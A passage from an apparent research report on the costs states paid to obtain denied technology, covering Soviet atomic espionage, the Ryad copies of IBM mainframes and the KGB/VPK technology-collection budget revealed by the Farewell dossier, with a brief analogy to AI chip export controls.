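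None of the enrichment spending contributed to the first bomb, which used plutonium. It wasn't all wasted, because the Soviet Union wanted many bombs, and a later design combining plutonium with uranium produced 50% more bombs from the same material. The Soviet Union knew what had worked elsewhere, but it still paid for a method that it soon abandoned.

### How much time the secrets saved

Most estimates of the time saved are between six months and two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) attributes that range to scholars, though some writers estimate three years or more. Shamberg reports that several Russian publications put the saving from the American design at one year. Early American opinion was more alarmed. After Fuchs's arrest, the Congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that he had done more damage than any other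 spy in history.

Much of the testimony comes from people with reputations to protect. In the 1990s two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Kvasnikov, claimed most of the credit for the Soviet bomb, which outraged scientists who had worked on it. Witnesses who credited the other side are more believable. Khariton, a scientist whose reputation was at stake, admitted in 1992 that the first bomb was a copy. Barkovsky, a career intelligence officer, said in 1996 that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems. Their accounts suggest that the spies supplied a proven design and some early guidance, and that the scientists and engineers did nearly everything else.

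That early guidance may have mattered as much as the design. In the first half of 1943 the intelligence services delivered detailed information on plutonium, which soon became the preferred route to a bomb. Kurchatov's laboratory was still tiny and could not have explored many alternatives. But nobody can say how long he would have taken to choose plutonium without the intelligence, since Soviet physicists had studied chain reactions before the war and might have settled on it unaided.

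Espionage seems to have saved the Soviet Union little time on production. Reed and Kramish report that it took 32 months to go from its first chain reaction to its first bomb test, compared with 31 months for the United States. According to Shamberg, designers had solved the bomb's main problems by January 1949, but Reed and Kramish report that there was not enough plutonium for a bomb until the end of June. For those last months, at least, plutonium production determined how soon the bomb could be ready.

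The secrets may still have been valuable despite this comparison, because a poorer country recovering from a devastating war might have taken much longer than 32 months without them. Even with the secrets, the design was not ready early. The government had asked for experimental models by September 1947 but later moved the deadline to March 1949, citing unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties. Designing an original bomb would probably have taken longer than copying a tested one, and the plutonium might then have been ready before the design.

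The Soviet scientists' own design gives a rough check on how much time the American design saved. They began experiments on their design in the spring of 1948 and tested it in September 1951, two years after the copy. It weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Khariton said that the decision to copy had slowed this work, so it might have been ready sooner without the American design, but its designers had also learned from building the copy. Without the American design, the first Soviet test could plausibly have come one to two years later, which fits the usual estimates.

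Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* quotes a RAND report that took a very different view. It held that the Russians should not have been far behind American knowledge and skill in 1945, and that it was surprising how long they took to build a bomb. This may be fair for the physicists, whose pre-war research was excellent, but it is harder to accept for industry. In 1945 the Soviet Union had almost no uranium, no reactor and no plant that made reactor-grade graphite in quantity.

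Research recorded separately in the American accounts took about 9 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending. If Soviet costs divided in a similar way, a state that stole every research result and trusted them all would still have had to pay around nine-tenths of the bill. The Soviet Union did not trust them all, and repeated much of the research. Stolen results can save more than the cost of the research if they stop a state from building the wrong factory, but the Soviet leaders built the electromagnetic plant anyway. The conclusion that espionage saved time but left most of the production cost in place therefore still holds, although it relies on an American breakdown because no Soviet one exists.

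### What Stalin knew about the price

Stalin's decision to build the bomb is better evidence of willingness to pay than Roosevelt's, because Stalin had a much better idea of the price and led a much poorer country. Roosevelt had only a rough forecast. Intelligence had reported what the bomb cost the Americans, Artemov writes, and the Soviet leadership understood from the start that matching it would strain the whole economy. Stalin still told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale".

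Stalin also valued certainty. The physicist Peter Kapitsa argued that the Soviet Union would never catch up by following the American path and should find its own. Beria, Kurchatov and the other project leaders replied that an original approach would raise the risk of failure and delay success indefinitely, and Stalin agreed with them. Khariton later said that with relations with the United States so tense, any choice but the tested American design would have been intolerable. For leaders in that position, a secret that makes success more likely may be worth far more than the research it replaces.

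The project's budget had some limit. The members of the Special Committee were also responsible for the rest of the economy, and Artemov finds that they sometimes refused the atomic managers' requests. At a Communist Party meeting in July 1953, deputy minister Avraamii Zavenyagin complained that when his staff asked for new plants, Beria told them they were spending too much and should keep to the five-year plan. Zavenyagin may have exaggerated, since Beria was under arrest by then and his former colleagues were collecting charges against him. If the story is true, Beria objected only to the cost of expansion, after the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

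## The Soviet copies of IBM mainframes

By the late 1960s the Soviet economy needed thousands of computers at prices that ordinary factories and ministries could pay, whereas Stalin's government had at first needed only a few atomic bombs and had accepted an enormous bill for the factories to make them. Planners decided to copy the System/360, a family of mainframes (large computers that serve a whole organisation) that IBM had announced in 1964. They called the copies the Unified System, or Ryad, from the Russian for "row" or "series". A state that could not break the controls on a governed AI chip might similarly try to make its own version of the chip without them.

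### Why planners chose IBM's design

In 1970 the Soviet Union produced about 800 computers and the United States about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Programs written for one Soviet model also generally would not run on another. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, whose models differed in size and speed but could run the same programs.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) says that by copying IBM's design, Soviet planners hoped to avoid a costly development programme, reach mass production sooner and use IBM's large library of software. The agency's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) considers lower risk an even more important motive. IBM had already sold the design with great success, and other Western firms had adapted it for their own products.

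The Soviet Union was severely short of software. Academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the commission that recommended IBM's design in January 1967, later estimated that the country's stock of software was at about the American level of 1960. His estimate appears in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977. Soviet mathematicians had also found that System/360 programs used a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on two leading Soviet machines.

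The government ordered development to begin in December 1967 and confirmed the choice of IBM's design two years later. The idea may be older, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Academy of Sciences official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier.

### The designers who objected

The ministry first gave the project to Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, which had designed the BESM-6, one of the most advanced Soviet computers. The institute did little with it. V. K. Levin, who took over the pilot project in 1967, writes in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the institute's scientists doubted compatibility was worth having. Lebedev told him that large and small computers would work on different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Many other designers thought their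 own machines still had plenty of room for improvement, and they already had factories and customers committed to those machines.

Some opponents found copying degrading. Others thought that without a reliable supply of IBM's documents, Soviet engineers might do better to improve on the design than to reproduce it exactly.

In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed a Soviet family of partly compatible computers called Ural, proposed following the machines of ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany instead of IBM's. Those machines were based on an American design similar to IBM's. Both companies were ready to help, while a US embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market. Deputy minister M. K. Sulim supported Rameev. The government looked into buying licences, but the foreign currency did not arrive in time and political quarrels made trade with the West unreliable. In December 1969 senior officials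 and scientists decided to stay with IBM's design, and Rameev and Sulim left the project.

The failed licence talks suggest that the state would pay only so much for computers, at least in foreign currency. The programme was also short of money and staff at home, so its leaders postponed the largest model, the ES-1060. A defender who assumed that Moscow would spend on every strategic technology as it had on the bomb would have overestimated its budget for computers.

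### What CoCom withheld

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom from 1949 to 1994. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them under its own laws. The lists covered computers, but the controls on chipmaking equipment probably did more to hold Ryad back.

The CIA reported that by 1973 the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American, British, Japanese and French chipmaking equipment despite CoCom's export controls, but had not managed to buy a complete chip factory. The US government had recently refused to let a company export two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs.

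Other controls were looser. Western governments approved the export of several System/360 computers to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them. The Soviet Union bought several dozen machines for etching circuit boards, mostly from the United States, for about $2 million. It also reportedly bought two complete circuit-board factories from France, and France supplied Poland with a chip-making plant.

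IBM was interested in the new market for compatible machines and held talks with the Soviet radio ministry in 1975 and 1976. Przhijalkovskiy writes that IBM could not get US government approval and that the talks ended after the war in Afghanistan began. Export controls became much stricter in the 1980s. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing, reports that by the middle of the decade Western firms could sell the Soviet bloc 8-bit microcomputers but not the more powerful 16-bit models.

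The Soviet Union would probably have built its own computers even without CoCom. "We are not interested simply in buying computers, even if credits are available," a deputy head of its science and technology committee told reporters. Part of the spending on Ryad therefore went toward having a domestic industry and does not belong in the denial premium.

### What the engineers copied

Soviet engineers closely copied the features of the System/360 that matter to programmers, but copied its electronics much less closely. They adopted its architecture, meaning its instruction set, data format and general organisation. The CIA called Ryad a "direct copy" in 1973. Levin rejects that description because the engineers designed the hardware themselves. In 1980 the CIA found that no Ryad model exactly matched any IBM model in arithmetic and storage.

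Soviet engineers had to redo the electronics because their components behaved differently from IBM's. Most System/360 models carried out each instruction by running a microprogram, a series of smaller steps that was held in a special memory and had to suit the speed of the circuits. IBM had used hybrid circuits, which combine separate components in one package, while Ryad used integrated circuits, which are made in one piece and ran at a different speed. This made IBM's microprograms practically useless, so the Soviet engineers had to write their own. They may have tried IBM's first, which could explain why early ES-1020s failed after delivery.

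The chips, too, were copies of a Texas Instruments series. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the originals, but production problems forced engineers to change the design. They added a transistor to reach comparable speeds. Soviet factories were then probably five to seven years behind American ones in the processes involved.

The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's documents had helped the copiers more than its machines had. The documents included published material and confidential papers, some of which the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) had asked its collectors to obtain. IBM had to distribute manuals to customers all over the world, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of them. The Soviet Union owned legally exported IBM computers, so it could also take part in SHARE, a users' group that exchanged programs. Soviet engineers could reproduce the architecture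 described in the documents, but often not the details of circuits and construction that were the main addition from a captured machine.

It is unclear how early the Soviets had IBM machines to study. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) says that the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360s in the mid-to-late 1960s. Levin recalls that the programme's main institute sent programmers to use an IBM computer in East Germany in 1970 and started up its first System/360, a second-hand one, in 1971. Other Soviet organisations may have had machines before then. In any case, the CIA pointed out in 1973 that a sample could shorten the work of building a prototype but not the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

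Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them, although software was supposed to be the main saving from copying. Programmers had to work around many small hardware differences, had little experience integrating and testing large systems, and found the job tedious. They left the system's commands in English, so some computer operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

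East Germany made the most faithful copy, the ES-1040. Its engineers took an IBM computer apart, measured the pieces and analysed the circuits. The CIA estimated that reaching production prototypes took at least 7,000 man-years of scientific and engineering work. The ES-1040 was reliable and could run an unmodified IBM operating system, though American analysts who examined one of its circuit boards found no Western board that it appeared to copy. The East Germans had better access to Western parts and expertise than their partners, so the labour alone does not explain their success.

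### A design without its industry

A mainframe needs many materials and parts that computer designers don't make. Przhijalkovskiy lists shortages of sealing plastic for chips, magnetic coatings, precision bearings, rolled metal for disks and motors for storage devices. Bad plastic made the chips unreliable, and dust caused problems in disk drives. American factories tested assemblies by computer, while Soviet workers used voltmeters and oscilloscopes and did much of the wiring by hand.

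Soviet engineers also misjudged which Western ideas were worth following. For the ES-1050, then the largest model in production, they chose circuit boards with twelve layers, probably under the influence of Western articles that praised multilayer boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits, because each extra layer meant more boards were ruined in manufacture. Some ES-1050s spent long periods after installation barely working. Soviet engineers had learned from the published literature that such boards were possible, but had missed American engineers' growing doubts about whether they were practical.

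The Polish ES-1032 gives some idea of how much the components mattered. Its designers broke the programme's rules by using a full range of Texas Instruments chips instead of the Soviet versions, which Przhijalkovskiy considers half as good. The Soviet ES-1033 had the same architecture and appeared two years later.

| | ES-1032 (Poland, 1974) | ES-1033 (Soviet Union, 1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 180,000 | 200,000 |
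| Cabinets for processor, memory and channels | 1 | 3 |
| Power supply | 23 kVA | 40 kVA |
| Floor space | 80 sq m | 120 sq m |

The Polish computer also had more compact boards and semiconductor memory, so the chips accounted for only part of the difference. But the Soviet Union could not yet mass-produce semiconductor memory either. Soviet rules made the problem worse by forbidding foreign parts that had no domestic equivalent.

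The defence ministry also added to the cost by requiring all Ryad hardware to withstand shocks of 15 times the force of gravity, although it bought only about a fifth of the machines. Przhijalkovskiy thinks this made the computers unreasonably heavy and expensive for civilian customers. Levin defends building to military standards as a way to guarantee quality.

### Delays, output and prices

Soviet planners meant to start series production in 1970. In August 1973 the CIA judged the programme to be at least three years late. It inferred from Soviet statements that the original goal was 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but it expected only a few hundred to be made that year.

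Output in 1975 was somewhat higher than that forecast. The CIA later estimated that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe built 886 machines that year and about 1,700 from 1971 to 1975, or 10 to 15 per cent of what the planners had expected. These figures may be too high, because the agency estimated 1,370 machines over the period for the Soviet Union alone, while Przhijalkovskiy counts 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together.

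The first prices looked very high beside those of IBM's older machines.

| Ryad model | Price in roubles | Price at the official rate | Rough IBM counterpart | IBM price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1030 | 900,000 | $1.24 million | 360/40 | $250,000 | 5.0 |
| ES-1050 | 3.5 million | $4.83 million | 360/65 | $1.7 million | 2.8 |

The ratios are only as reliable as the exchange rate, which the Soviet government set at about $1.38 to the rouble. The ES-1030 would have cost the same as its IBM counterpart if a rouble had been worth 28 cents, and the ES-1050 if it had been worth 49 cents. No single exchange rate makes both machines match IBM's prices. The CIA suspected that the government was subsidising the larger machine, the ES-1050.

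The agency also said that the prices reflected the cost of building prototypes, which normally falls as production grows. But its 1977 report gave the published price of an ES-1030 as 920,000 roubles, after factories had built several hundred. A state commission set prices, so the production cost may have fallen without a matching cut in the price.

Comparing two Soviet computers avoids the need for an exchange rate. The ES-1030 cost 2.8 times as much as the Minsk-32, the older machine it was meant to replace, and in practice ran about 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast. Customers therefore paid at least as much per unit of speed as before, and needed more highly skilled staff to run the new machine. In the United States, by contrast, the change to integrated circuits had made computing much cheaper.

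### What the whole programme cost

The only total on record here is a forecast Dorodnitsyn made in 1967, before most of the work had begun. He expected Ryad's hardware and software to cost 10 billion roubles to develop. The CIA converted this to $13.8 billion and compared it with an estimated $5 billion for IBM's System/360, which would make the copy 2.8 times as expensive as the original. At the official 1967 rate of about $1.11 to the rouble, the forecast comes to $11.1 billion, or 2.2 times the System/360 estimate.

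Neither ratio is reliable enough to use. They compare a forecast with an estimate of money spent, and the two sums may not cover the same things. In accounts of the System/360, the $5 billion usually includes research, engineering, factories and the computers that IBM built to rent out.

Ten billion roubles is also implausibly large for development alone. The entire Soviet computer industry produced about 9 billion roubles' worth of equipment from 1971 to 1975, of which Ryad accounted for 937 million by the CIA's estimate. Dorodnitsyn's figure would make more sense if it included new factories and perhaps the computers themselves. In 1971 a senior planner spoke of making 12,000 to 15,000 advanced computers within five years. At 525,000 roubles each, the later price of the small ES-1020, 12,000 machines would have cost 6.3 billion roubles.

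Staff numbers allow another rough check. The programme's chairman spoke of 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers, at 70 plants across the bloc. If, for illustration, each scientist or engineer cost 3,000 roubles a year and each of the others 2,000, five years of labour would cost 300 million roubles for the first group and 3 billion for the second. Many of them must have worked on other products too, since the American computer industry employed only about 172,000 people in 1972. These figures suggest that research and engineering cost hundreds of millions of roubles, and that the whole programme probably cost billions.

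Foreign purchases were a small part of the programme's cost. In 1973 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union might import $100 million to $200 million of production equipment and technology over the next few years. One later project, a circuit-board factory in Minsk built with a French company, cost $55 million. Even if the whole programme cost only 5 billion roubles, or $6.9 billion at the official rate, $200 million would be about 3 per cent of it, though that leaves out the cost of secret collection. Acquisition cost would again be a very poor guide to what the state spent.

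### Why the lag grew

In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers had been about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. In its 1977 report, the agency had estimated that the Soviet Union was roughly ten years behind in computer technology as a whole.

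Soviet engineers picked up Western design ideas much faster than they could copy whole products. The ES-1033 used a way of connecting the parts of its processor that Western makers of IBM-compatible machines had adopted only a couple of years before. But a new architecture could reach customers only after engineers had studied it, designed hardware for it and found factories to make the parts. IBM introduced the System/370, the successor to the System/360, in 1970, before the first Ryad had passed its tests. Soviet engineers completed their first versions of the System/370 in 1977.

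Chips caused the longest delays. Designing a Ryad computer took at least three years, so its main components were out of date by the time it reached a customer. In 1976 the American firm Amdahl and Japan's Fujitsu began making computers with gate arrays, dense chips that a manufacturer can adapt to many purposes. Soviet chip factories long refused to make them because each computer needed several hundred types in small numbers, and such orders were unprofitable. Przhijalkovskiy dates the first Ryad with experimental gate arrays to 1988, twelve years after the Amdahl and Fujitsu machines. The factory chosen to produce it declined, saying it lacked money and equipment. Przhijalkovskiy's account supports the CIA's forecast of a growing gap, at least for components.

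Copying had also committed the Soviet bloc to following IBM. If its engineers departed from IBM's architecture, they would lose access to new IBM software and might make their customers' existing programs useless. Following IBM became harder as the company moved more of its operating system into confidential microprograms.

### The case for copying

The Soviet Union got far more computers from Ryad than from its own designs. Soviet factories built 454 BESM-6s and 3,906 Minsk computers, the main second-generation series. By Przhijalkovskiy's count, Soviet factories and their Bulgarian partners built 16,919 Ryads between 1970 and 1997, excluding the East German machines. Output averaged about 1,060 a year from 1976 to 1990, roughly a third of the lower target for 1975 but enough to make Ryad the standard Soviet mainframe.

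Compatibility with IBM had lasting value. By the late 1970s about 85 per cent of civilian computer users in the West had machines with IBM's architecture, so most new commercial software ran on it. Soviet organisations could at last share programs and keep them when they bought a larger machine. After the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,500 users replaced their Ryads with cheap second-hand IBM computers, and Russian companies helped customers move their old software to the new machines.

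An original family of Soviet computers would have needed the same kinds of chips, disk drives and operating systems as Ryad, from the same factories and with fewer programs to start from. It might have avoided some awkward compromises with IBM's design, but not the shortage of good components. Lebedev's supporters could argue that Ryad took money and engineers away from original work. The BESM-6 was an excellent computer, and in the early 1970s specialists disagreed over whether the ES-1050 was any better.

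Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers and became serious competitors to IBM. Japan had an advanced electronics industry, and both companies could buy Western equipment freely. A company that could make the parts could therefore keep up with IBM while using its architecture. The Soviet bloc had the same architecture and much of the same software, but after twenty years of investment it still could not make the chips soon enough to keep up.

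## The Soviet technology-collection programme: a budget for theft

Some of the confidential IBM papers that helped Ryad's designers came from a collection programme that served the whole Soviet arms industry. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) ran the programme and set aside money each year to buy Western hardware and documents. Soviet officials recorded a budget for this programme, whereas historians have to estimate acquisition costs for the bomb and Ryad from scattered payments and forecasts.

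### From a request to a priced order

The VPK brought together the ministers for the main defence industries and oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. The fullest published account of its technology collection is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

Collection began when engineers in the design bureaus of twelve industries asked for a Western document or product sample. The VPK turned the requests it approved into "requirements" and assigned each to one or more collectors. Each requirement named the ministry that wanted the item and the agency that had to get it. It could also give a priority code, a maximum price, and the company or even the person known to have the item.

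The main collectors were the KGB and the GRU, the military intelligence service. The KGB's scientific directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had about 1,500 officers abroad, who all collected technology alongside their other work. The VPK also used the foreign trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences, two state committees and the intelligence services of Eastern Europe. The Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 per cent of the fulfilled requirements, and about 90 per cent of those that Soviet officials judged most significant.

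The number of requirements grew by about 15 per cent a year. American officials attributed this to Soviet dependence on Western ideas and to the collectors' success, but the ministries may also have had little reason to limit their requests. Hanson, an economist who saw some of the Soviet collection files in the mid-1980s, explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that when planners approved an enterprise's request for an input, they also provided the money for it. He was describing legal purchases, but a central reserve for illegal ones probably encouraged requests in the same way.

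### How the West got the accounts

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, evaluated what the scientific directorate collected, so he saw its plans as well as its results. In 1981 he began passing documents to French counter-intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. Weiss, in *Duping the Soviets*, puts the total at 4,000 documents. Weiss worked on technology policy for the US National Security Council and read the material after President Mitterrand offered it to President Reagan that July. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) reports that Vetrov never asked for money. The West therefore paid about as little for the programme's accounts as the Soviet Union had paid for the design of the plutonium bomb. The KGB discovered what Vetrov had done and executed him in 1983.

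The CIA's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* (1982) gave Congress an early description of the programme. The Defense Department published most of the numbers in its 1985 report without naming their source. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* later confirmed that the 1985 report drew on the Farewell papers.

### The reserve and the price of one item

The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense valued at $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, which works out to an average of about 143,000 roubles, or $400,000, per requirement.

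Few of the recorded individual sums are close to that mean. The table shows some of them, converted at the report's own rate. Most are minimums, because American officials published them as "more than" a round number.

| Item | Roubles approved | Dollars | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester for memory chips | 4,500,000 | $12.6 million | 31 |
| MK 46 torpedo | over 1,250,000 | over $3.5 million | 9 |
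| Research documents on missile defence | over 200,000 | over $560,000 | 1.4 |
| Memory for a cruise missile's computer | 170,000 | $476,000 | 1.2 |
| Documents on the space shuttle's control system | over 50,000 | over $140,000 | 0.35 |
| Excimer laser | over 20,000 | over $56,000 | 0.14 |

The sums for the chip tester and the missile memory were the most that collectors could spend. These limits may show only what officials expected the items to cost, not how much they were willing to pay. The VPK rated the missile memory "most critical" and allowed 170,000 roubles for it. The chip tester had a lower priority but a limit 26 times as high, perhaps partly because the ministry wanted to buy several for its production lines as well as one to copy. The VPK also amended and reapproved requirements each year, so it could raise a limit that proved too low.

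Collectors could sometimes pay far less than an item was worth. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) that an engineer might accept $100,000 for something that cost $5 million. The engineer was selling access to an employer's property, so the bribe did not have to cover its development cost.

The annual reserve of $1.4 billion is a poor guide to what the VPK would spend on any one target. The highest recorded limit, for the chip tester, was less than 1 per cent of that reserve. But a defender who relied on the $400,000 mean would have underestimated the tester's budget by a factor of 31. The tester's budget may not have been the largest, since American officials published only a few of several thousand sums, and the VPK could presumably have moved money to a target that mattered more.

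### How often the collectors succeeded

The VPK's collectors met roughly a third of their requirements each year, at least in part. American officials took this as evidence that Western security and export controls were working to some extent. Other accounts give higher success rates. The National Academies panel reported that collectors had fully met 50 per cent of requirements from 1976 to 1980, and Weiss gave a figure of two-thirds to three-quarters.

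The figures may be compatible, because collectors kept pursuing requirements that they had missed. If they had a one-in-three chance of meeting each requirement in a given year, they would meet 56 per cent within two years and 70 per cent within three. The real chances must have varied widely by item, from a conference paper to a torpedo. Still, an annual success rate overstates the strength of a protection against a state that can try again the next year.

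Much of what the collectors obtained was easy to get. About 90 per cent of the 100,000 documents they acquired each year were unclassified. Soviet military researchers used only about a fifth of the documents, but about half of the 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware.

### Reserve and savings

The ministries reported that Western technology had saved them 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. If the VPK reserved half a billion roubles in each of those years, the savings were only 56 per cent of the 2.5 billion total, and on those figures alone the state would have lost money by stealing technology.

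But the VPK may not have spent the whole reserve. If it met a third of the requirements, spent the average amount on each of those, and spent nothing on the rest, it would have spent about 830 million roubles over the five years, and the savings would have been 1.7 times that. Nobody has published the actual spending, so we cannot tell whether the programme paid for itself even by this narrow measure.

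The savings figures are also incomplete. They probably include running costs such as salaries, bonuses and some testing, but not buildings and equipment that industry no longer needed. They cover only part of what the collectors acquired, and exclude the value of getting a better weapon or getting one sooner. The reserve was for purchases, so it probably left out the collectors' salaries. It also left out the economic concessions that Moscow often gave its allies in return for their intelligence services' help, and the labour of adapting the acquired technology.

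A few successes may have produced much of the benefit. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years and 35 million roubles in developing a new radar. That sum is about 245 times the average reserve for one requirement. Officials rated only 5 to 10 per cent of the requirements they met as most significant, so the programme could have wasted money on most of its targets and still saved more than it spent.

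The Office of the Secretary of Defense found that Western technology cut up to two years from Soviet research projects at an advanced stage and up to five years from those at an early stage, but that the basic time needed to field an advanced weapon stayed about the same. The Soviet military gained more capable weapons and freed researchers for other projects.

### Two exchange rates in one report

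The 1985 report converts the VPK's reserve at about $2.80 to the rouble and the research savings at about $1.60. It describes the first result as purchasing power and the second as the dollar cost of equivalent research, but does not explain why the rates differ so much. The National Academies panel cites a third rate of $1.47, which the US government calculated for 1980. Converting the 1980 figures at the highest rate instead of the lowest nearly doubles them.

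| | Roubles | Dollars in the 1985 report | Dollars at $1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reserve | 500 million | $1,400 million | $735 million |
| Research savings in 1980 | 400 million | $640 million | $588 million |
| Savings as a share of the reserve | 80% | 46% | 80% |

The savings came to four-fifths of the reserve in roubles but less than half in the report's dollar figures, because the two sums were converted at different rates. Using two rates is not wrong in itself, but it distorts the ratio between the sums.

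A purchasing-power rate is also doubtful for a reserve meant for foreign purchases. If VPK officials priced foreign goods at about $1.47 to the rouble, the reserve was worth about $735 million and the mean requirement about $210,000. At that rate, the limit for the chip tester falls to $6.6 million.

### Equipment for whole factories

The VPK mainly wanted single samples and documents. A second, separate programme, run by the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services, bought production equipment in quantity. It used false export licences, front companies and smuggling to get machines past CoCom's controls, and bought some equipment legally.

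Chipmaking was a leading target of the programme. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally obtained 30 machines for growing crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces, ten mask aligners and three circuit testers. Some purchases may have equipped an entire production line.

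Private traders did much of the collecting for a fee or commission. Richard Mueller, a West German, once had more than 75 firms in Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large American computers to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but the National Academies panel reported that some got through. Soviet buyers paid such traders well, though not extravagantly, and would pay more if a deal became riskier. These fees were part of the denial premium, since a buyer who could purchase openly would not have needed a smuggler.

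The 1985 report puts the value of all hardware diverted over two decades at "perhaps billions of dollars", and says diversion was probably worth far more than the VPK's programme. This is hard to reconcile with the VPK spending $1.4 billion a year on purchases, which would have come to $14 billion in ten years. Either diversion was worth tens of billions, or the VPK spent well under $1.4 billion a year on purchases.

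In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied machine tools and controllers that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* puts their earnings at $17 million and $10 million, and gives estimates of the damage to the West of $10 billion to $30 billion. Those estimates measure what the West lost, not how much more the Soviet navy would have paid.

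Western experts disagreed about whether espionage or the diversion of equipment did more harm. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a journalist's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that espionage normally yielded less than wholesale diversion. Senior intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that espionage was more valuable to the Soviet military. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products did little harm, because the Soviet Union lacked the manufacturing skill to copy them. It made an exception for machines, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, that a factory could use to make many other products.

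### Expulsions and doctored goods

Vetrov identified more than 200 KGB officers who collected technology abroad. Western governments used his information against the network, and 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials in 1983, many of them working under trade cover. Weiss writes that the campaign expelled or compromised about 200 officers and their sources, and that KGB technology collection in Europe collapsed. The published figures are not enough to test this claim. According to Oleson, Vetrov stopped supplying documents in February 1982, before most of the expulsions. The 1985 report's forecast that collectors would meet more than 5,000 requirements in 1981–85 came from the VPK's own projection.

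Weiss also claims credit for a deception that he proposed to William Casey, the CIA's director, in January 1982. The United States would use the list of Soviet requirements to supply goods that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and that false plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything the collectors brought them. Distrust had already made a lot of extra work for Kurchatov's team when it checked the stolen bomb documents.

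The best-known part of the story is the least certain. Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, claimed that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Oleson repeats the claim but also cites the scholar Thomas Rid, who found no media reports from that year confirming it and considered the evidence too weak to count. A former KGB official denied the story, and the US government has released no evidence for it. Accounts also conflict on whether the Soviets detected the wider operation. Weiss says they never did, while Oleson says they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology. Some deception probably took place, since Weiss was close to its planning, but there is no sound basis for estimating what it cost the Soviet Union.

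### How far to trust the American figures

The Defense Department published the 1985 report to win support for tighter controls. Gates (1985), then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told recipients in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that thousands of copies would go to defence contractors, foreign governments and others. His mailing list included a Senate aide and a policy director at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He hinted that the CIA had written the report, which did not name the organisation that prepared it.

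American officials had a reason to make the losses look large, and so did the Soviet officials whose figures they used. The National Academies panel warned that the officials who wrote the Farewell papers may have exaggerated their success to impress their superiors. A former intelligence official on Reagan's staff recalled the FBI concluding that others were overstating the losses.

The panel reviewed the intelligence itself and confirmed that the Soviet effort was massive, well financed and often effective, but it found estimates of what the effort achieved much less convincing. The 1985 report estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. The panel put the lag in most technologies with both civilian and military uses at 5–10 years and saw no sign that it was shrinking. It also rejected a separate Defense Department study of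 the value of technology transfer as unconvincing.

The panel also disagreed with the case for tighter controls. It held that successful espionage could not justify changing the rules on civilian goods with military uses, because export controls do not stop spies. This objection does not depend on whether the report's figures are correct.

The reserve and the price limits are probably more reliable than the savings, because officials used them to direct collectors and had less to gain by inflating them. Later writers have sometimes misread these figures. In 1997 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Soviet Union had spent $1.4 billion a year on "salaries and bribes", but the 1985 report had described money reserved for buying hardware and documents.

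## Pakistan's centrifuge procurement

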